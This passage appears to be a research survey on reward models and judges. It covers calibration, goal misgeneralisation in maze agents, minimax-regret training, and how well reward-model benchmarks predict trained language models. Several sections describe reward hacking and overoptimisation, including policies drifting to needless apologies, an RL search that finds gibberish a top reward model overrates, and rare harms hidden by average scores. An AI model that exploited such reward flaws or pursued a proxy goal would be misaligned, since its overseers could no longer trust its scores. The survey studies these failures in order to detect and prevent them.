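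Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a more controlled comparison, testing a judge built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The control judge used the same language model but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. The researchers calibrated both judges with the same two-parameter fit on 1,024 answers written by other models, then left them unchanged. They used each judge to train a small language model, the policy, on mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the researchers checked all 25,600 answers per run against the answer key. Further runs used the answer key itself or random numbers as the reward.

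| Reward | ECE during training | Brier score during training | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Control judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| New judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The new judge stayed better calibrated than the control while the policy changed. The average reward it gave never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. But halving the calibration error improved the policy by only 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor do not claim that the new judge trains a better policy than the control.

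They attribute this to the training method, which compares each answer's reward with the average of its group of eight. In 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so better judgement could add almost nothing. The comparison also cancels any miscalibration that shifts the rewards for a problem equally. If a judge underrates every answer to a problem by 0.1, the average also falls by 0.1, and the policy learns the same thing. In groups with a single correct answer, the new judge ranked that answer first 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the control, but such groups are a minority.

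The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems, where calibration might have helped most. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed before training, the judge's mean stated probability was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. On the full set, the judge had been slightly underconfident. The policy from the separate run, which also received partial credit for correct steps, reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for training with the answer key. That gap could be chance, since each reward had only one training run. All the training was on mathematics. On a fixed set of programming answers, only 74 percent of those the judge rated above 0.9 before calibration were correct. Recalibrating the judge with 100 labelled programming answers reduced the ECE there from 0.142 to 0.090, but Agnihotri and Kapoor have not yet trained a policy on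 a judge recalibrated this way.

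## Average and worst-case regret when training and deployment differ

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave less reliable probabilities on programming answers than on mathematics. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the situations in deployment differ from those in training or testing. Average regret can also change after a shift, but it can rise only by a limited amount if no case becomes much more frequent.

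### How far an average can rise

Let p(x) be the share of case x in testing, q(x) its share in deployment and r(x) the policy's regret in that case. If q(x) ≤ K p(x) for every case, then

Σ q(x) r(x) ≤ K Σ p(x) r(x).

If no case is more than K times as frequent in deployment as in training, average regret grows at most K-fold. The only other assumption is that regret is never negative. Suppose a route planner has an average regret of 0.2 minutes in a town where 5 percent of days are snowy, and its owner moves it to a town where 15 percent are. Snowy days are three times as frequent, so K is 3 and the new average is at most 0.6 minutes. It reaches 0.6 only if all the regret came from snowy days.

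The bound is useless for a case that testing left out, because K is then infinite. One can treat such cases separately:

deployment average ≤ K × test average + s × m,

where s is the deployment share of the cases that grow more than K-fold, and m is the largest regret in any of them. If the new town also has floods on 2 percent of days, and the planner can lose up to 60 minutes on such a day, floods may add 1.2 minutes to the average. That is twice the limit for everything else, and the test average of 0.2 gives no information about the 60. An evaluator who wants to know m has to look for the worst case.

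Cases that are merely rare cause much the same trouble. If something happens on one trip in 1,000, a test of 1,000 trips has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Even a perfectly measured average can favour the wrong system. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) compares two driving models that learn by imitating people. One predicts a car's position in a wide lane slightly better but responds worse to rare hazards. Suppose this model scores 0.001 points higher than the other on each ordinary trip, but 50 points lower when a hazard appears, on one trip in 100,000. Its average is still higher by about 0.0005 points.

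### The mouse that runs to the corner

A simulated mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost as much as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse runs to the corner anyway.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some agents remain coherent and goal-directed in new environments but pursue a goal that earned high reward only in the training ones. This differs from ordinary incompetence, because the mouse that runs to the corner can still find its way without bumping into walls. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but not in some others.

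*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, examines which training objectives rule this out. A level is a single maze, with its walls and starting positions. A level separates the two goals if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can lose more than some amount C under the true goal.

### Two theorems

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of training levels separate the goals. A corner-runner is optimal in the other 99 percent and loses at most 1 in each separating level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Now suppose 90 percent of deployment levels separate the goals, and the corner-runner loses more than 0.9 in each. Its average loss is then more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

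The first theorem generalises this example. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in deployment. The optimiser has tolerance ε, so it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of those policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC.

The loss of 0.81 is consistent with the K-fold bound. The share of separating levels rises from 1 to 90 percent, so K is at least 90 and the bound is at least 90 × 0.01 = 0.9.

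The second theorem concerns Savage's minimax regret criterion, applied to levels. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the policy's expected regret is largest, and the policy is trained to make that regret small. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 in each level and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any deployment mix. The corner-runner's worst-case regret is above 0.9, so it does not qualify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal under every mix of levels is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

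The tolerance of 0.01 is much harder to achieve in the second theorem than in the first, because it applies to every level instead of the average. If ordinary training got within 0.0001 of the best average, and no level became more than 90 times as frequent in deployment, the loss there would be at most 0.009. The first theorem also shows only that the optimiser may return a bad policy, not that it is likely to.

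More precise optimisation doesn't help when training contains no separating levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves as a lemma that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge substantially in some other situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal in that situation.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

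Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of separating levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the policies on levels that nearly all separated the goals.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
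| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | Many keys, few chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix and maximises the average return. The two regret-seeking methods add an adversary, a program that stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy on them. One, prioritised level replay (PLR), can store only levels that the random generator produces. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for instance by moving a wall, to make more levels of the same type.

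With the cheese in the corner, every version of the regret-seeking methods worked at a share of 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL performed best when it used exact regrets, which the experimenters calculated by solving each maze. This combination was robust in all three worlds at nearly every share they tried, including very small ones. The policies that failed did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in separating ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill.

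Exact regrets are rarely available in practice, so the experimenters also estimated regret as the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. Suppose the best policy opens three chests, but the mouse wastes time on keys and has never opened more than one. The estimated regret is about zero, although the true regret is about two chests. Separating levels have few chests, so the mouse seldom does well in them by luck. Their estimated regret therefore stays low, and the adversary passes over them when it should select them.

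Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) had already found in *No Regrets* that common estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate instead, so much of the training takes place in levels the agent has mastered. *TRACED* (2025) describes two such estimates. One resembles the formula above, and the other averages the positive errors in the agent's own predictions of its return. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

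Running ordinary training for longer only partly made up for the lack of an adversary. In the dish world, when one level in 1,000 was a separating level, ordinary training gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-seeking methods after 200 million.

Robustness depended on the mouse's input as well as the choice of objective. In the dish world, the input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust, even when separating levels were rare. An evaluator who knew only the average training return and the share of separating levels could not have predicted this difference.

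### What the guarantee takes for granted

The second theorem assumes that the adversary can calculate regret under the true reward, including in rare levels. The simulator supplied this reward in the experiments, but reward learning provides only an estimate of it. If the learned reward mistakenly favors reaching the corner, then running to the corner has no regret under that reward in any maze. The adversary could not detect the error, and minimax regret would train the mouse to run to the corner in every maze.

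Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. One way would be to let the adversary choose the reward as well as the level, much as Regan and Boutilier's procedure searches for the worst possible reward. But some regret can then be unavoidable. In the dish world, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. If a reward for cheese and a reward for the dish are both still possible, a mouse that chooses by coin toss has an expected regret of about half a point when the objects are far apart, and no policy has a smaller worst case. More training can't reduce this regret, but asking a person which reward is correct might.

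The set of levels must also contain the ones that occur in deployment. If the training mix had no separating levels and ACCEL's edits could not create any, the adversary had none to select. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere prevented the failure even when the mix had no separating levels. In another test, the separating levels in training had the cheese in a region around the corner, and the test levels had it anywhere. Some regret-seeking runs coped with this, while ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover levels outside the set. The developers of a driving system still have to think of the flooded bridge, or build a simulator that can produce one.

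Training must also come close to the minimax policy. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that earlier guarantees hold only if the policy and the adversary reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone. Training is not guaranteed to reach one. Their own method provably converges, but to a point that small changes cannot improve, which may be far from the best worst-case regret. In their experiments, they relaxed some of the proof's assumptions to improve performance, and the method beat earlier ones in two of three environments.

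### Regret that no policy can remove

Minimax regret can fail completely if the policy cannot observe all the information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses T-shaped mazes where the goal is at one of two ends and the agent cannot see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and choosing the wrong end loses 1. A policy given the goal's location would score 1, but an agent that has to guess scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 and no training can reduce it. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which are solvable and worth at most 0.9.

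| Policy | Regret in T-mazes | Largest regret in ordinary mazes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, never solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two policies have the same worst-case regret, although one is plainly better. Their average regret differs under any mix of mazes that includes ordinary ones. During training, the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the others. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

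It occurred in their experiments even though they gave the adversary exact regrets. In one game, the agent chose among 64 levers, of which one was correct. The adversary could hide the answer, and the points were ten times larger when it did. Guessing a hidden answer had a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer was never more than 2. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers, and the agent failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see the answer. In another experiment, four simulated robots had to learn to walk, but the adversary could instead demand an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. PLR again trained the robots mainly on the impossible task. The four-legged robot scored −50 on walking with PLR and 257 with the proposed remedy.

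That remedy works in rounds:

1. Find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and note which levels the adversary selects.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Minimise the worst-case regret over the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Each round keeps the original guarantee and can only lower the worst regret in the levels that remain. In the lever game, the resulting agent guessed hidden answers as well as PLR's agent did and was perfect when the answers were visible. But the method requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, and practical versions stop after a few rounds. Beukman and colleagues also designed their experiments to have a lot of irreducible regret. They concede that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly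 because one policy could do well in every level and partly because the regret estimates were inaccurate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later added irreducible regret to their second theorem. The permitted loss becomes ε + g, where g is the irreducible regret under the least favourable mix of levels minus the irreducible regret under the deployment mix. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, g is 1 − 0 = 1. The theorem then permits a loss of more than 1 point in mazes where at most 0.9 can be lost, so it guarantees nothing.

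### Why maximin return fails too

Maximin, which means training on the levels with the lowest return, does not require regret estimates, but it does not separate a skilled mouse from one that never moves. Some mazes have walls all around the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them, and the lowest return is zero for both mice.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the cheese-in-the-corner world. For most training mixes, about 80 percent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The policies did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward. An adversary that selects levels for high regret discards unsolvable ones, since no policy can do better in them. It selects too many T-mazes instead, where a better-informed policy could do better but the agent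 cannot.

### Training objectives and evaluation measures

A quantity can be useful for choosing training levels but useless for judging the finished policy. One example is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. It is highest at p = 0.5, and Rutherford and colleagues got more robust agents by training on levels where it was high. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score because exact regret is intractable in complex environments. But learnability is zero both for levels the agent always solves and for levels it never solves, so as a measure of safety it would not distinguish complete success from complete failure.

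Conversely, worst-case regret can be a sensible check on a policy trained in the ordinary way. When 10 percent of levels were separating levels, ordinary training produced mice that went to the cheese, and a test for high regret could have confirmed this even though training did not use such a test.

Rutherford and colleagues evaluated agents on their worst levels as well as on average. They sampled 10,000 solvable levels, ran each agent ten times in each, and picked out the levels where it did worst. They then reran the agent in those levels, because some of the first results were bad luck. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success in every level would still succeed six times or fewer in about 128 of the 10,000. In a robot navigation task, the training methods had similar success rates over all levels, but the agents trained for learnability did clearly better in their worst levels.

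If no case can become more than 20 times as frequent in deployment as in training, the highest average regret that any shift can produce is exactly the mean regret over the worst 5 percent of training cases, because the most harmful shift puts all the weight on those cases. A corner-runner that loses 1 point in 1 percent of levels has a mean regret of 0.01 overall and 0.2 in its worst 5 percent of levels. A policy that loses 0.01 points in every level has a mean regret of 0.01 in both. The K-fold bound uses only the overall average, so it is 0.2 for both policies. However, the tail mean still covers only the cases in the sample.

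Another option is to give each requirement its own test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a requirement as a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold, and measure the probability that a system violates a randomly drawn requirement. Better prediction on wide roads then cannot make up for hitting obstacles. They also propose holding back some requirements during training, to test whether success extends to requirements the system was not trained on. Their simplest guarantee requires 2,952 new requirements and 59,040 examples in all to estimate the gap between the average squared violation on new and on training requirements to within 0.1, with 90 percent confidence. The draws must also come from a population that represents what people want, which is harder to achieve.

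Regret may be the wrong scale for judging harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that a shortfall from the optimum does not distinguish a disappointing system from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random sequence of states. If the best return is 100, the baseline 40 and the orthogonal value −500, a policy that returns 50 has a regret of 50 but is still better than having no agent. A policy that returns −230 is halfway from the baseline to the orthogonal value. However, they define performance as an expected value, so frequent gains can hide a rare catastrophe here too.

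### No direct comparison found

A single search of the research literature found no study comparing average regret, worst-case regret, Bayes risk and calibration as predictors of behaviour after a distribution shift. Such a study may still exist, since one search can easily miss it.

The closest result is Rutherford and colleagues' finding that methods with similar averages differ in their worst levels. This compares two of the measures, but on randomly generated levels rather than in a separate deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a shift, but it compares training methods and scores all the policies by their average return afterwards. Gleave and colleagues used an unseen maze to test a reward distance, which is not one of the four measures. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) connects calibration with regret in theory. It shows that the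 payoff a decision maker could gain by recalibrating forecasts equals the swap regret, which is the loss from not having replaced each action with the best alternative for the cases in which it was chosen. It does not test which of the two measures predicts behaviour in a new environment.

A direct test would be to train many reward learners, calculate all four measures before the shift, and check which one best predicts regret afterwards. The learners would have to report probabilities, because a policy that only outputs actions has no calibration score. All four measures would also need to use the same test cases. If the search for worst-case regret included the deployment levels but the average did not, worst-case regret might predict better only because it was based on more information.

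## Reward-model scores as predictors of what a trained language model does

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models with a simpler measure, usually ranking accuracy, which is the share of test prompts on which the reward model rates the preferred answer above the rejected ones. They score many reward models on a benchmark, train a copy of the same language model with each, and check whether the higher-scoring reward models produce better language models. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the relationship between ranking accuracy and the trained language model's performance remains poorly understood.

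### How optimisation outruns the test set

If r is the reward model's score and n the number of test prompts, then

accuracy = (1/n) × number of prompts where r(preferred answer) > r(every rejected answer).

A score of 4.1 against 4.0 counts as much as 9 against 1, and every wrong ranking costs the same.

The test answers are also fixed, while training changes the answers that the reward model scores. In policy gradient training, the most common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Over many updates, the language model moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.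 If only one test prompt in 200 involves a needless apology, this flaw lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but once the language model starts producing such apologies, training may make it apologise in every answer.

The usual name for the result is overoptimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a time and then falls. To study this without paying for endless human labels, researchers let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The gold model labels the training data for smaller reward models and later judges the policies trained on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this method to fit curves to the gold reward. For best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, the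 curve is

gain in gold reward = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the choice has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, because the chosen answer must be one of the N samples. With 16 samples, the K-fold bound from the previous section therefore limits the reward model's average error on the chosen answers to at most 16 times its average error on ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because many small updates can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one.

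### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark predicts both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. On most prompts, the reward model must find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The final score is the unweighted average of six domain scores: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. The best model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

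To test best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selected answers was 0.87. They then trained Tulu 3 by reinforcement learning on 17 reward models, and benchmark scores predicted the results only roughly. The scores identified the poor reward models, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results.

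Some reward models with top benchmark scores, built on models from a different lineage than the policy, often failed to improve it at all. For example, Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model but went through different later training, and reward models built on Llama Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They report the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would still score well.

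*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses a check for such a decline that takes little compute. It plots the true score of the answer the reward model picks as the number of samples grows to 32, and compares the curve's highest point with its end. If the end is lower, the reward model is already picking worse answers when it has more to choose from.

Scores on other benchmarks also correlate only weakly with downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow the wishes of individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. Two older data sets reached at most 0.14. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score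 that also checks the reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, which only needs the answers ranked correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is not true of policy gradient training, which also depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. When reward variance is low, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

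Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the variance of the first model's scores is 1,600 times that of the second's. According to the theorem, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so this lower limit is nearly 12 times as high for the second model. Multiplying all the second model's scores by 40 would remove the difference. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, a low variance suggests that the large differences in a model's scores involve answers the policy rarely writes.

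The main experiment used six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public data set. The sixth was made by flattening the gold reward without changing its order. The table shows three of the six and the gold reward.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
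| Trained on the data set's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly when trained on the flattened reward than on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the gold reward did worse than training on one of the learned rewards. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only six reward models. Razin and colleagues built the flattened one to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, which helps make the correlation with accuracy negative.

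Reward variance predicts how fast a policy learns, but not whether it learns the right thing. In longer training runs, policies trained on a learned reward stopped improving on the gold reward sooner than policies trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes got worse. In a second experiment, with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

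### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

In their 2026 paper, Shang and colleagues ask which mistakes in a reward matter for policy gradient training. In the simplest case, with one prompt and answers that have no features in common, each update changes an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) in proportion to

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

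In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.15. The average reward is therefore 0. The table compares the true reward with an incorrect one that treats the mediocre answer as bad.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Erroneous reward | Push |
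|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the best one because it is so much more common. The best answer's probability falls at first, since probabilities must add up to 1, and the policy stays on the mediocre answer for a long time. Under the erroneous reward, only the best answer gets a positive push, so the policy learns it without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

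This helpful error can also hinder learning. One experiment trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying only one could leave the model stuck on the easy one. Giving no reward for partial success avoided this in about half the runs, but in the other half the model learned neither constraint.

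A reward model can make two kinds of harmful error. It may score a bad answer above the best one, in which case optimisation can lead to the bad answer. It may also give a moderate score to a common bad answer, and the policy can then stall on that answer, much as it does on the mediocre answer in the table.

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's starting average, because training then still pushes the answer's probability down. Errors on very improbable answers are harmless too, but the proof covers only answers whose starting probability is below a tiny limit, which shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose, for answers like those in the table, that the reward model gives a bad answer 1 instead of −1, and that the resulting policy may differ from the correctly trained one by at most 1 percent in any event's probability. After ten updates at the simulations'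 learning rate, the limit is about one in two million. After twenty, it is about one in 50 billion. Errors on more probable answers may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so a safety evaluator cannot dismiss an overrated answer just because the untrained model rarely writes it.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the first harmless case to adjust ranking accuracy. Let V be the average score that the reward model gives to the starting policy's own answers to a prompt. Then

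harm-aware accuracy = (1/n) × number of prompts where r(every rejected answer) < max(r(preferred answer), V).

Suppose V is 0.2, the preferred answer scores −0.4 and the rejected one scores −0.1. The pair counts as a mistake under plain accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would make neither answer more common. If the rejected answer scored 0.5, the pair would count as a mistake under both. Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than plain accuracy, and it reaches 100 percent for a reward model that rates the policy's own answers above everything in the test set. Since V depends on the policy, the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different language models.

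The measure was tested by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 13 reward models each. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions.

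A developer who must choose one reward model cares less about the whole ranking than about the top pick. Shang and colleagues therefore also score each measure by its regret,

100 × (largest gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / largest gain,

where the chosen reward model is the one that the measure ranks highest. This is regret as in the earlier sections, with reward models in place of policies and the gold reward in place of the true one. Their published gains imply the following values.

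| Language model | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The first two columns use prompts from the policy's own training set, and all three use ArmoRM's preferences as labels. Choosing by plain accuracy gives the same reward model for every language model, because plain accuracy doesn't depend on the policy. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gives the best reward model for both Llama models. It does worse for OLMo, but there the
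chosen model led by 0.880 to 0.878, a difference of one prompt in 500. RewardBench 2 prompts gave the worst choice in every row, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a mismatch in prompts matters.

Regret in this sense covers only the top pick, so it can miss a very harmful reward model further down the list. One small reward model from the InternLM2 family had a plain accuracy of 83 percent. It was the best of the 13 teachers for OLMo, with a gain of 0.28, but it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's gold reward by 1.95 and Qwen's by 0.97. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B in only 0.9 percent of cases. If a measure had picked this reward model for Llama-3.2-1B, the regret would have been 526 percent.

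The accuracy scores did not clearly distinguish the harmful reward model from helpful ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harmful reward model had the same harm-aware accuracy, 0.850, as one that produced a gain of 0.39. Its official RewardBench 2 score was poor, at 39.0, but another reward model scored 30.6 and produced a gain of 0.40. Training a policy revealed the problem, as it did with the Mirage reward in the maze, although one run may not be enough because results can vary widely between runs. On a second data set, the same combination produced an average change of −0.69 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

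### Reworded and adversarial answers

Changing the test answers can also reveal weaknesses before training. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes that should leave the ranking of two answers intact, such as typos, paraphrases and extra quotation marks. In the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, right answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, so it had partly learned the format instead of the mathematics. The most accurate of seven standard reward models lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

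They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Domain | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
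| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new reward model lost less accuracy than the standard one in every domain, even on kinds of change that were not in its training data. It also led to better answers, which an AI judge preferred in up to 59 percent of comparisons. On safety, however, it was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop there was no advantage.

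Other shifts have milder effects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3 to 65.7 percent when random words replaced some words in the answers, and to 70.3 percent when the prompts were in other languages.

Testing a reward model on random changes is a poor way to predict what an optimiser will find. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that a reward model overrates. The reward model at the top of RewardBench 2 scored the resulting gibberish far above answers by GPT-5 in nearly every case. It gave random gibberish very low scores, so a test with random text would have suggested that the reward model was safe. The search left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so ordinary training is less likely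 to produce such gibberish.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for answers that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. Such disagreement helps find mistakes without human labels, unless both models make the same ones.

### Gains that can hide rare harm

Nearly all the gains in these studies are in average gold reward or average benchmark score. A gold reward model is a stand-in with its own errors. When Shang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a different gold model, the two models ranked about one pair of answers in five differently. The seven tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-N sampling cover skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, but none tests safety.

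An average score over a few thousand answers can miss rare harmful behaviour. A policy that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times would give 100 of them a day over a million daily conversations. Shang and colleagues judged each policy on 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, so such an answer would probably not appear in their sample. Even if one appeared and scored 10 points below the rest, it would lower the average by only 0.002, while repeated training runs of Llama-3.2-1B typically differed by about 0.01.

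Harm can also increase while average performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from a reward model that judges images. During training, the robots succeeded more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. Checking whether the true reward fell would have missed this, and the reward model's overall evaluation hid its weakness on the cases that training made more frequent. The experimenters found the failure because they counted it separately, using the simulator's record of what the robot had done. For a chatbot, somebody has to name the harmful behaviour in advance and search the trained model's answers for it, including in rare situations where pursuing a proxy goal and pursuing the true one lead to different behaviour.
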